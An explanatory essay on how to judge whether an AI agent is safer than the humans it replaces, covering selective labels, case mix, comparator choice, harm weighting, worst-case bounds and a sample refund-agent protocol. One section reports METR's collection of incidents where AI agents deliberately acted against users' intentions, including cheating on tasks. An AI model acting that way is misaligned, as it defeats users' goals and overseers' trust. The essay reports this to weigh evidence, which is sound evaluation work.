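# How to judge whether an AI agent is safer than the human it replaces

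## Why the two observed failure rates cannot simply be compared

An AI agent is safer than the people it replaced if it causes fewer bad outcomes than they would have caused on the same cases. Evaluators call the rate of bad outcomes people would have caused the human baseline. It cannot be observed directly, because people did not handle those cases. Logs show how often the AI failed on its cases and how often people failed on theirs, but comparing these two rates is misleading because the cases can differ. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists have studied this problem, mostly in courts, banks and hospitals, and mostly before AI agents existed.

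Suppose a company receives 10,000 support cases a month, 8,000 of them easy and 2,000 hard. Its staff fail on 1% of the easy cases and 6% of the hard ones. The company then brings in an agent that would fail on 1.5% of the easy cases and 10% of the hard ones. The agent handles the easy cases and passes every hard one to the staff, which is called a hand-off.

| Who does the work | Failures on 8,000 easy cases | Failures on 2,000 hard cases | Total |
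|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Agent does everything | 120 | 200 | 320 |
| Agent keeps easy cases, people get hard ones | 120 | 120 | 240 |

The agent is worse than the staff on both easy and hard cases, and total failures have risen by a fifth since it took over the easy ones. But the failure rate in the new log is 1.5% for the agent and 6% for the staff, so a manager may well conclude that the agent is four times safer. The staff are working as well as before, but their rate has tripled from 2% because they no longer handle the easy cases that used to lower it.

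The misleading gap of 4.5 points combines two differences. The agent does 0.5 points worse than people on easy cases, but people do 5 points better on easy cases than on hard ones. The second difference has nothing to do with the agent, and it outweighs the first. It comes from case mix, the proportions of easy and hard cases that each party handles. The hand-off rule may be sensible, because it avoids 80 of the failures that the agent would cause if it handled every case, but it still invalidates a direct comparison of the two failure rates.

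Such reversals occur in real data. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examines 349,156 proposed changes to the configuration files that define servers, networks and access rights. Project maintainers accepted 87.4% of the changes that AI agents had helped write under a developer's name, against 78.9% of human changes. Adjusting for the size of the change, the tool and the month cut this lead from 8.5 points to 6.2. But when the researchers compared changes within the same project, the acceptance rate for agent-assisted changes was 4.0 points lower than for human changes. Developers had been using the agents in projects with higher acceptance rates overall: maintainers accepted 86.2% of human changes there and 75.6% elsewhere. This is about as clear an example of case mix reversing a result as field data provide, although acceptance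 is not the same as safety, and Barrak and colleagues warn that developers' experience and review practices may differ even within a project.

Companies sort cases even more heavily in customer service. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that Alibaba ran on its Taobao shopping platform in August 2024. Only 5.8% of 680,676 chats were standard enough to count as suitable for the agent. Of the 11,069 chats that the agent then took on, it finished 35.0% without help. A monitoring algorithm sent 44.1% to a person because the problem was beyond the agent and another 8.6% because the customer was getting annoyed, and human supervisors took over the remaining 12.3% on their own judgment. Comparing the chats that the agent finished alone with those that people finished would therefore mean comparing chats selected twice for ease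 with nearly all the rest. Alibaba could avoid this problem because, unlike most companies that deploy an agent, it had randomly chosen some workers to go without one, and they handled both the easier chats and the rest.

### Two ways for an outcome to go missing

Every support case in the example has an outcome, but the log doesn't show what outcome the other party would have produced. In much of the older research, even more is missing, because a refusal prevents any outcome from occurring. A jailed defendant cannot miss a court date, and a refused loan cannot default. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In machine learning, a "label" is a recorded outcome, and labels are selective when outcomes are recorded only for cases that a decision maker accepted. Medical researchers had described the same problem much earlier. *Target Recoverability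 under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983 on "verification bias", the error in estimates of a test's accuracy when only some patients, chosen by their doctors, get a definitive diagnosis.

Outcomes are missing only where the AI is more lenient than the human. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that made very small loans. Where the AI was stricter than the loan officer, the officer had made the loan, so D'Amour could check the AI's suspicion against the repayment record. Where the AI was more lenient, there had been no loan and so there was nothing to check. Data from a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, give an idea of how many cases can lack outcomes in this way. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) tabulates 943 hearings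 in which a judge decided without seeing a risk tool's recommendation. In 195 of them, the judge released someone without a deposit when the tool would have recommended cash bail, and the court's records contain what those people went on to do. In 89 hearings, the judge required cash bail when the tool would have recommended release without a deposit. How those 89 people would have behaved if released without a deposit is unknown, and any verdict on the tool depends partly on that.

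Datasets sometimes record missing outcomes as good ones. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) describes clinical datasets in which patients who never had a laboratory test are counted as free of the disease. In such data, a hospital that tests fewer people appears to have healthier patients.

The other kind of gap arises when only one party handles a case, so nobody sees what the other would have done. An evaluator can usually run an AI system on an old loan application to see what it would have recommended. But as D'Amour points out, once an officer has decided with the AI's advice, nobody can observe how the same officer would have decided without it.

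A deployed agent often has gaps of both sorts. Doctronic's agent renews prescriptions in Utah. According to Medical Economics (2026), it sends an order to the pharmacy if the request passes its checks and defers to a clinician if it is uncertain, and patients it does not clear can get a video visit with a physician. Nobody sees what a doctor would have decided when the agent renews on its own, or learns whether the medicine would have done harm when a request ends without a renewal. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites figures, published by the broadcaster KUER in October, showing that the agent completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. (Physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes out, so the low share doesn't measure only the agent's caution.) Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription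 refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The 91% leaves out every request that the agent did not recommend renewing. It also measures physicians' opinions, which may not match what happened to the patients.

### Notation

A few symbols make these gaps easier to keep apart. The set-up follows Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, with some letters changed. For each case:

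- X stands for the recorded features, such as an applicant's income or a ticket's category.
- U stands for unrecorded information: facts that the human saw and used and that are missing from the data, such as a defendant's manner in court.
- D is the decision, 1 for accepting the case and 0 for refusing it.
- Y is the outcome that would follow acceptance, 1 if bad and 0 if good.
- R is the outcome in the records, and R = D × Y.

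The last line expresses the selective labels problem. If D is 0, then R is 0 whatever Y would have been, so a zero in the records may mean a good outcome or no outcome. The original papers may code D differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues, for example, use D = 1 for the stricter decision.

The acceptance rate, P(D = 1), is the share of cases that a decision maker accepts, and a lenient decision maker is one with a high acceptance rate. The failure rate, P(D = 1 and Y = 1), is the number of bad outcomes among accepted cases divided by all cases received, including refused ones. Someone who refuses everything has a failure rate of zero, so the figure means little without the acceptance rate. (The 1.5% and 6% in the support example are instead shares of the cases that each party finished.) This definition also treats refusals as harmless by convention, which works well enough for measuring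 a lender's losses but misses the harm to a patient who is refused a prescription and runs out of blood-pressure tablets.

For loans and bail, a single Y is enough if we assume that a borrower repays or defaults regardless of who approved the loan. In support work, the outcome depends on who handles the case, so each case has two possible outcomes, Y(AI) and Y(human), and only one of them happens. The log holds the average of Y(AI) over the cases the agent kept and the average of Y(human) over the cases that went to people. The evaluator needs the average of Y(AI) − Y(human) over a single set of cases.

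### Good predictions and good decisions

Developers often answer doubts about a system by citing its accuracy on past cases. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) explains why this is not enough. Its algorithm, trained on New York City arrest records to predict who would fail to appear in court, reached an AUC of 0.707 on defendants whom judges had released. (AUC is the chance that the algorithm ranks a random person who failed to appear above a random person who did appear; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect.) In a court that releases half of its defendants, no algorithm could improve on judges who already sort people perfectly into the riskier and the safer half, however high its AUC. If the judges released people at random, even a weak algorithm with the same AUC in both courts would help. AUC measures prediction quality (how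 well the scores fit the outcomes of accepted cases), not decision quality (how well the AI sorts all the cases compared with the human who sorts them now). Similarly, the support agent's 98.5% success on easy tickets does not show that it is better than the staff, who would have managed 99%.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) also notes that a model trained on the accepted cases estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the risk among cases with given features that a human had already judged acceptable, rather than the needed P(Y | X), the risk among all cases with those features.

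One way to correct the comparison is to match each refused case with accepted cases that have the same recorded features, and use their outcomes to estimate what would have happened. This works if, among cases with the same recorded features, the human's choice was unrelated to the outcome, an assumption economists call selection on observables. It fails when the human acted on relevant information that was not recorded. Suppose 1,000 loan applicants look identical on paper. An officer meets them all, turns down 400 who seem evasive, and lends to the other 600, of whom 30 (5%) default. If the 400 had received loans, 80 of them (20%) would have defaulted. An AI that sees only the paperwork would accept all 1,000. Matching predicts 50 defaults, but there would be 110. A larger sample or a better statistical model would not fix this, because the applicants' recorded features are already identical.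 If the officer's impressions had been worthless, 50 would have been about right, and the records of the 600 borrowers would look the same in either case. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) therefore gives a range of possible answers when the decision maker saw more than the data contain.

Unrecorded information can come from more than one person. A loan exists only if the bank offers it and the applicant accepts it, and Rambachan and colleagues observe that applicants probably use private knowledge when deciding whether to accept. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the state's prescription pilot should depend on access to the patient's existing health record. An evaluator who has only the agent's inputs cannot correct for something that a doctor read in the chart.

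Adjustment can fail even when the records are complete. It needs overlap, which means that each kind of case had some chance of being handled in each of the ways compared. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so the data may include no released defendants of that kind. The support company has no overlap at all. Even with a column marked "easy" or "hard", its new log has no easy case that a person finished and no hard case that the agent finished, so the two can't be compared on cases of the same difficulty.

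### Ways around the gaps

Every remedy relies on assumptions, and before trying any of them an evaluator has to settle which human, which harms and which cases to compare. Bounds give the lowest and highest values that the data and the stated assumptions allow. Quasi-random assignment, such as a rota that allocates cases for reasons unrelated to their risk, lets an evaluator compare strict and lenient people on similar caseloads. Contraction, which researchers applied to bail judges, takes the cases that the most lenient human accepted and removes those that the AI ranks riskiest. For cases that no human accepted, specialists can estimate what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses such estimates for patients whose neurological recovery nobody could observe. A randomised trial assigns cases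 at random to the AI, a human or the two together. Where the AI is already at work and no trial is running, as with driverless taxis, analysts can build a human baseline from records of people doing comparable work. If an agent hands off its hard cases, the evaluator can follow every case to its end, whoever finished it.

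## Choosing which human, which harms and which cases to compare

The choice of human alone can decide the result. In a shop where ten refund clerks handle equal shares of the requests, nine might decide 1% wrongly and the tenth, who is new, 11%, for an average of 2%. An agent that got 1.8% of the same requests wrong would do better than the average but worse than nine of the ten clerks. Replacing the new clerk with the agent would reduce errors, but replacing any of the others would increase them. An evaluator who has seen these figures can choose the comparator that gives the answer they prefer. They can do the same with harms and cases, so all three choices should be written down before anyone sees the data.

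### Which human

The average worker is the easiest to find data on, and is the right comparison if the agent takes an equal share of everyone's work. But the average includes people who were tired, untrained or drunk. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport's summary of responses to a British call for evidence on self-driving vehicles, reports that some respondents thought the average would set an unambitious standard. Several pointed out that the public expects far more of such vehicles than of human drivers, as it does of trains and aircraft.

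Comparing the agent with the workers it displaces shows whether harm fell when the agent took over, which is usually what an employer or a regulator wants to know. But the standard then depends on how the employer ran things before. A firm that put untrained temps on its night shift will easily show that an agent improves on them. It can also be hard to say who the displaced workers are. If a company stops hiring but dismisses nobody, they are people who never held the job, so there is no record of their mistakes.

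A third possibility is to ask what a careful and competent person would have done, whether or not the actual workers met that standard. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses this standard for self-driving vehicles. It requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles with two aims: authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and road safety in Great Britain should be better with them than it would otherwise be. A fleet could achieve either aim without the other. If cars slightly safer than the average driver replaced average drivers, they would reduce crashes even though they were less safe than a careful driver. Cars as safe as a careful driver could still make road safety worse if most of their passengers would otherwise have taken the train.

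The phrase was already the legal benchmark for human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had considered two other standards for self-driving vehicles. One was to be as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, and the other was to be safer than the average driver. Everyone they consulted wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but agreed on little else. The department's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), recounts this history and proposes that the vehicles be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers. The department considers this a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes competent drivers who aren't always careful.

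This comparator is hard to apply because crash records don't show which drivers were careful. The department's draft principles therefore focus on behaviour, such as controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. The department decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Britain has too few self-driving vehicles to produce statistically useful figures soon, local collision data are unreliable in places, and collision counts arrive too late to inform the decision to authorise a vehicle. Under the draft, any data on human drivers should come from comparable places and circumstances and sufficiently represent drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

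The Department for Transport expects vehicles that behave like careful drivers to be as safe as careful drivers. That is plausible but unproven, and the department warns that self-driving vehicles may bring different risks. Driving examiners learned what to look for by watching people, so they may miss faults that people rarely have. In the same way, a refund agent could follow every step in the staff manual and still pay a fraudster any clerk would have found suspicious. Annual monitoring under the Act is meant to check outcomes, but it starts only after vehicles are on the road.

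Nobody has yet authorised a vehicle under this standard, because the Act forbids it until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026), and the final version should go to Parliament in 2027 (UK government, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). A separate permit scheme for passenger services has moved faster. On 23 April, Lightwood announced that the government was laying the regulations for it (*Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, 2026). But on 4 September, Popa reported that nobody had yet used the permit route and that London's first robotaxi service was running under ordinary private hire licences, which require a human in the car (*Why London's first robotaxi still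 has a driver in the seat*, 2026).

The last candidate is a human who already uses AI tools. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, report that 66% of American physicians use large language models. They gave 101 physicians real requests for specialist advice to answer under three conditions: without AI, with a chat interface to the model GPT-5.4, or with any tool they liked. The physicians did better in both conditions that allowed AI, though still worse than many AI systems working alone. An evaluator who compares a medical agent with doctors barred from using AI therefore credits the agent with gains that many doctors have already made. The any-tool condition is closer to current practice. Its disadvantage is that the baseline shifts whenever the tools improve, so the evaluator has to record their versions and the date. (Whether to deploy people and AI together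 is a separate question, which a trial can test directly.)

For most deployment decisions, the best main comparator is the workers being replaced, with the tools they use today, because the comparison then measures the real change in harm. A careful, competent worker is a good second comparator, because a badly run workplace could otherwise set too low a standard.

Sometimes no records exist for the chosen human, and the evaluator has to recruit people and test them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers should report about such tests. It covers AI models' chemical and biological abilities, but its section on human baselines draws heavily on more general work by Wei and co-authors from the same year. Developers should report how many people they tested, their qualifications and how they were found, as well as the time, tools and incentives they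 had. They should also report any difference between the human test and the AI's, and give both sets of results with the same statistics and margins of error. Citing Wei and co-authors, McCaslin and colleagues explain that small samples give noisy baselines, so the evaluator should calculate in advance how many people are needed, and that a test shortened to save money on participants may no longer be comparable with the AI's.

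Unmotivated human participants make the AI look safer than it is in a safety comparison, so a company that wants to deploy an agent has little reason to pay its human testers well. In tests for dangerous abilities, such participants instead make a model look more dangerous than it is. Three developers' reports from spring 2025 also gave many of the details in the standard inconsistently and omitted a few altogether, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025).

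### Which harms

A simple count of failures gives a refund that is £2 short the same weight as one paid into a stranger's account. In the next example, the clerks and an agent each handle 10,000 comparable requests. The clerks make 190 minor errors and 10 grave ones, while the agent makes 100 minor errors and 20 grave ones. The agent therefore has 40% fewer failures but twice as many grave ones. In the table, each minor error has a weight of 1, and the weight of a grave error varies.

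| Cost of one grave error | Clerks' total cost | Agent's total cost | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 120 | Agent |
| 5 | 240 | 200 | Agent |
| 9 | 280 | 280 | Equal |
| 20 | 390 | 500 | Clerks |
| 50 | 690 | 1,100 | Clerks |

The result flips when a grave error is given 9 times the weight of a minor one, because the agent avoids 90 minor errors and adds 10 grave ones. Publishing this break-even weight is more useful than publishing a single score, because readers then only have to decide whether a grave error is worse than nine minor ones. But the figure is uncertain, since it depends on just 30 grave errors. A 95% confidence interval for the agent's extra grave errors runs from about −1 to 21. At 21, the break-even weight would be about 4, and at zero or below, the agent would be safer at any weight.

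Weights can only correct for harms that are on the list. In their work on bail, Kleinberg and colleagues described the problem of omitted payoffs, in which an evaluator scores one outcome when the human was balancing several. An algorithm that predicts only missed court dates may seem to beat a judge who was also trying to prevent violent crime or keep a parent in work. Unlike the problem of unrecorded information, this one would remain even with perfect data on missed court dates, because the score leaves out some of the judge's goals.

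Suppose 100 customers without a receipt each ask for a £40 refund, and 20 of them are lying. The clerks pay everyone because they don't want to turn away honest customers. An agent refuses all 100. If we count only fraud, the agent does better, because the clerks lose £800 and the agent loses nothing. But the agent has also refused 80 people who were owed money, so if each of those refusals does more than £10 of harm, the clerks made the better choice. The same calculation also helps when a benefit can't be measured, because it shows how large the benefit would have to be to change the verdict.

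Harm from inaction is particularly easy to leave out of a comparison. Wu and colleagues had specialists rate thousands of possible actions in 100 real cases, including how harmful it would be to omit a needed one. The AI systems' advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, but it would have looked perfectly safe under a score that counted only harmful recommendations.

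### Three ways to score

After listing the harms, the evaluator needs a rule for combining them. In this example, 10,000 people request refunds, and 9,500 of them are entitled to one.

| | Approved | Wrongful payments | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 9,000 | 300 | 800 |
| Agent A | 9,000 | 200 | 700 |
| Agent B | 8,000 | 100 | 1,600 |

One rule is to compare failures at equal acceptance rates. This prevents an agent from looking safe merely by refusing more, and it requires no weights for the two kinds of error. Agent A approves as many requests as the clerks but makes 100 fewer wrongful payments. It must therefore approve 100 more requests from people who are entitled to payment, so wrongful refusals also fall by 100. When the agent and the clerks decide the same cases and each case has one yes-or-no outcome, an agent that makes fewer errors of one kind at an equal acceptance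 rate always makes fewer of the other. Evaluators cannot apply the rule to Agent B until someone loosens its threshold to approve 9,000 requests, which may be impossible if the agent gives decisions without risk scores. The rule also takes the clerks' acceptance rate as given, even if they were too lenient.

Under a stricter rule, an agent counts as safer only if it is at least as good as the human on every outcome and better on at least one. Agent A meets this standard, but Agent B and the agent with fewer but graver errors do not. The rule doesn't require people to agree on weights, and it doesn't allow one group to be made worse off for another's benefit. (The British draft has a milder version, which says self-driving vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users.) But the longer the list of harms, the more often neither the agent nor the human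 counts as safer, and chance alone can make a good agent look slightly worse on one of them.

Weighting each type of error by how bad it is always gives an overall comparison. Agent B makes 200 fewer wrongful payments than the clerks but 800 more wrongful refusals, so it beats them only if a wrongful payment is more than four times as bad as a wrongful refusal. It is hard to agree on such ratios, or even on which errors are grave. Two expert reviewers rated the severity of harm in ten incident reports for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). They worked from the same instructions, but their agreement score was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Ten reports are a small sample, but the result suggests defining severity by things that people can count, such as pounds lost or days until someone fixes the error.

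A sensible order is to report each harm separately, check whether the agent or the human does better on all of them, and weight the harms against each other only if neither does. The evaluator should set a range of weights in advance and report whether the same one comes out safer across the whole range.

### Which cases

Comparing the agent and the staff on all cases shows what would happen if the agent replaced everyone. For the support company described earlier, that means 320 failures instead of 200. If the agent will handle only easy tickets, the relevant figures are its 120 failures and the 80 that staff would have produced on the same tickets. This comparison matches the actual deployment, but it holds only while the hand-off rule stays the same, because an update that makes the agent more confident also makes it keep harder tickets instead of handing them off.

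For decisions such as approving a refund, investigators can check only the cases where the clerk and the agent disagree. If both would approve a request, or both would refuse it, replacing one with the other doesn't change who gets paid. The clerks and Agent A might agree on 9,400 of the 10,000 requests, with the agent right in 400 of the other 600 and the clerks right in 200. Those 600 requests account for the agent's entire lead of 200 fewer errors, so investigators have 600 files to check instead of 10,000.

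*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) focused on such disagreements in bail decisions and found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. It is easy to read too much into results like this. Agent A is right in two-thirds of disagreements, but it lowers the overall error rate only from 11% to 9%, and checking only the disagreements would miss the 700 requests that both parties got wrong. This method also fails for a support chat, where the agent and a person may both try to solve the problem and only one succeeds.

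### Why incident collections cannot settle it

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compiled *Documented AI Agent Incidents* for a 2026 risk report. It describes 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes about its models), three from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that asked to remain anonymous. Ranking developers by these numbers would mostly measure how much each had published. METR also warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

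The collection is good evidence that agents can do such things, but we can't tell from it whether they do them more often than people. It includes neither the number of tasks the agents handled nor a matching count of employees who exceeded their instructions and hid it. Forty-four incidents would be a dreadful record over a thousand tasks, but over a billion tasks it might compare well with that of any human workforce.

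Larger databases have the same gap. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count depends on how much a system is used, how much harm each use causes and how likely someone is to report the harm. If an agent becomes half as harmful per task while its use grows tenfold, the count rises fivefold, assuming the reporting rate stays the same. The number of entries can also differ greatly from the number of harms. When they searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But the estimated number of harmful conversations behind those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the later entries each described many cases.

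Mengesha and colleagues suggest estimating use separately and tracking harm per use over time, since a constant reporting bias largely cancels out. The bias would not cancel out in a comparison between AI and people, because journalists write about an agent that deletes a customer's files, while people's ordinary mistakes, like minor car crashes, often go unreported. The 1,901 incidents in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) come from databases that rely on media coverage and so over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers and deployers can collect much fuller data on their own systems. An evaluator should therefore start from the deployer's log of all cases and look for the harms among them.

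### A protocol for a refund agent

The protocol below is for an invented shop. Its opening question names who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period, as Mengesha and colleagues recommend. The verdict rule follows McCaslin and colleagues, who ask developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion and whether they put this on record beforehand. During the test, clerks decide every request as usual. The agent decides the same requests in the background, and its decisions don't affect customers.

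The rarest harm determines how large the test must be. Suppose the clerks and the agent would each send 10 payments in 10,000 to the wrong account, and never the same ones. Then 60,000 requests would produce 120 such errors between them, and the 95% confidence interval would extend about 3.6 per 10,000 on either side of the measured difference. That is just narrow enough to be useful if the tolerance is 5 per 10,000.

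| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Among customers who request a refund of up to £200 between 1 February and 30 April 2027, how many per 10,000 requests would suffer or cause each harm listed below if the agent decided, and how many if the clerks did? |
| Decision at stake | Whether the agent may decide these requests without a clerk |
| Human comparator | The 24 clerks who do this work now, in proportion to the requests each handles. Second baseline: those who passed their last two audits |
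| Clerks' conditions | Normal time targets and software, including the AI tool that summarises messages. Clerks do not see the agent's decisions |
| Agent | One named version. Any change to its instructions, permissions or hand-off rule restarts the test |
| Cases | All requests, about 60,000. Where the agent would hand off, the clerk's decision counts for both. Separate results for requests the agent would decide itself |
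| Harms | Wrongful payment: the policy gave the customer no right to a refund. Wrongful refusal: it did. Misdirected payment: the chosen account is not the customer's |
| Other aims of the clerks | Keeping regular customers and helping people in hardship. Goodwill refunds within the policy are not wrongful payments |
| Weights | Wrongful payment 1, wrongful refusal 2, misdirected payment 20. Repeat with 5 and 50 for misdirected payments |
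| Checking | Investigators who don't know which party made which decision examine every disagreement about the account, 1,500 other disagreements chosen at random, and 500 random agreements to estimate errors that both make |
| "Safer" | The 95% interval for extra misdirected payments stays below 5 per 10,000, and the agent's weighted cost is lower at all three weights, with 95% intervals that exclude zero |
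| "Not safer" | The agent's weighted cost is higher at all three weights, with 95% intervals that exclude zero |
| Any other result | Undecided. The clerks keep the work |
| Known difference | Clerks can phone a customer. The agent, running in the background, cannot |
| Record | The head of audit signs this page and lodges it with an outside auditor before 1 February. Later changes carry a date and a reason |

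## What the records can settle without further assumptions

The shop in the last example could send investigators to check disputed refunds. A lender cannot check loans it never made, but it can work out the lowest and highest number of defaults that could have resulted if an AI had decided its old applications.

Suppose a loan officer received 1,000 applications and approved 800, and 40 of those loans defaulted. Given the same files, the AI approves 700 of the 800, including 21 that defaulted, and refuses the other 100, including 19 that defaulted. It also approves 100 applications that the officer refused. In the table, x is the unknown number of these 100 that would have defaulted, and z is the unknown number that would have defaulted among the 100 that both refused.

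| AI | Officer | Applications | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | 700 | 21 | 679 |
| Refuses | Approves | 100 | 19 | 81 |
| Approves | Refuses | 100 | x | 100 − x |
| Refuses | Refuses | 100 | z | 100 − z |

The officer's decisions led to 40 defaults, and the AI's would have led to 21 + x. Since x is between 0 and 100, the AI's total is between 21 and 121. These limits are called worst-case bounds because they allow for the best and worst possible missing outcomes. The AI causes fewer defaults than the officer only if x is below 19, the number of known defaults it avoids.

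A larger sample would not narrow this range. With 100,000 applications in the same proportions, the AI's total would lie between 2,100 and 12,100. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an extreme case in which the records contain outcomes for only a quarter of the population, half good and half bad. One model predicts a good outcome for everyone and another predicts a bad one. Each is wrong on half the recorded cases, and they would stay tied even with unlimited data of the same kind. If all the hidden outcomes are good, the first model is wrong for 12.5% of the population and the second for 87.5%. If they are all bad, the figures are reversed.

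### When the worst case is good enough

Sometimes one side has fewer failures even in the worst case. If the AI had approved only 15 of the applications that the officer refused, and all 15 had defaulted, its total would have been 36, still below 40. More generally, the records prove that the AI causes fewer failures whenever its extra approvals are fewer than the failures it avoids. An AI that approves nothing the human refused meets this condition if it avoids at least one failure, which is another reason to look at refusals.

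*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* develops the same idea for replacing one algorithm with another. It compares algorithms on three measures: their accuracy for each of two groups of people, and the gap between the two groups' acceptance rates. An algorithm is on the frontier if no other does at least as well on all three measures and better on at least one. To test an existing algorithm, the researchers assume it was right in every case where the outcome is missing. If a rival still makes fewer errors, it would do so whatever the missing outcomes were.

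For example, an old and a new credit model might disagree on 180 applications, 30 of which have no recorded outcome. If the new model is right on 100 of the other 150 and the old one is right on 50, the new model makes at least 20 fewer errors, even if the old one is right on all 30 applications with no recorded outcome. The paper applies this test to both groups at once and proves that if the old algorithm fails, a single alternative is more accurate for both groups and at least as even-handed, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. The proof assumes that the records contain both good and bad outcomes for every kind of case, which rules out data like New Hampshire's on murder arrests.

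This test is harder to pass when the AI would replace the person whose refusals created the gaps. To fill in the missing outcomes in that person's favor, we assume that every refused applicant would have defaulted. In the loan example, the AI would then have 121 defaults.

### Counting wrongful refusals

Turning away someone who would have repaid is also an error. Of the 100 applicants whom only the AI refuses, 81 repaid, so the AI makes 81 wrongful refusals there. The officer makes 100 − x among the 100 whom only the officer refused. Both also make 100 − z wrongful refusals among the applicants whom neither approves. Adding defaults and wrongful refusals gives:

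- AI: 21 + x + 81 + (100 − z) = 202 + x − z
- Officer: 40 + (100 − x) + (100 − z) = 240 − x − z

When we subtract the officer's errors from the AI's, z cancels and leaves 2x − 38. The AI therefore makes between 38 fewer and 162 more errors than the officer.

Calculating each party's error range separately and then comparing the two gives much too wide a range for the difference. The AI makes between 102 and 302 errors and the officer between 40 and 240, so the AI's errors minus the officer's would range from −138 to +262. But the −138 pairs the AI's best case with the officer's worst, and these cannot occur together. The AI makes only 102 errors if all 100 applicants whom both refused would have defaulted, while the officer makes 240 only if none of them would have.

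The break-even point is still x = 19 whatever the weights, because the AI and the officer approve the same number of applications. When acceptance rates differ, the answer can depend on the weights. The AI that approves only 15 of the officer's refusals has fewer defaults than the officer even if all 15 default, but it also wrongly refuses 81 people whom the officer approved. If the two kinds of error count equally, it makes between 47 and 77 more errors than the officer. The records are enough to show, without any assumptions, that this AI does better on defaults and worse on total errors.

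### The general method

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, turn this arithmetic into a general method. D and Y are the human's decision and the outcome, as before, and T is the AI's decision, with the same coding as D. Each combination has a joint probability:

v_y(t, d) = P(T = t, D = d, Y = y)

There are eight of these, one for each entry in the last two columns of the table. The records give the four with d = 1 directly. The four with d = 0 are unknown, but they form two pairs with known sums. In the loan example, v₁(1, 0) + v₀(1, 0) must equal 0.1, because for 100 of the 1,000 applications the AI approves and the officer refuses.

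The evaluator then writes the difference between the AI and the human on some measure in terms of these probabilities. For the total error rate it is:

[v₁(1, 0) − v₁(0, 1)] + [v₀(0, 1) − v₀(1, 0)]

The first bracket is the difference in bad approvals and the second the difference in wrongful refusals. Every term concerns cases on which the AI and the human disagree. Guerdan and colleagues call the difference between the AI and the human "regret", and the regret interval runs from its smallest to its largest possible value. They prove that for the total error rate, this interval is narrower than the one from separate ranges by at least twice the uncertainty about cases that both refuse. In the loan example, z could be anything from 0 to 100, and the interval's width shrinks by exactly twice that range, from 400 to 200.

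Cases that both parties refuse still affect some measures. One is the share of all would-be defaulters that each party approves. The AI's share minus the human's is (x − 19) / (40 + x + z), so z affects the size of the gap but not which party does better. If x is 0, the AI's share is lower by 47.5 percentage points when z is 0 and by 13.6 points when z is 100. For the share of refusals that were justified, z cancels only if both parties refuse the same number of people. The share of approved loans that default does not depend on z, so the new method gives the same interval as the old one for that measure.

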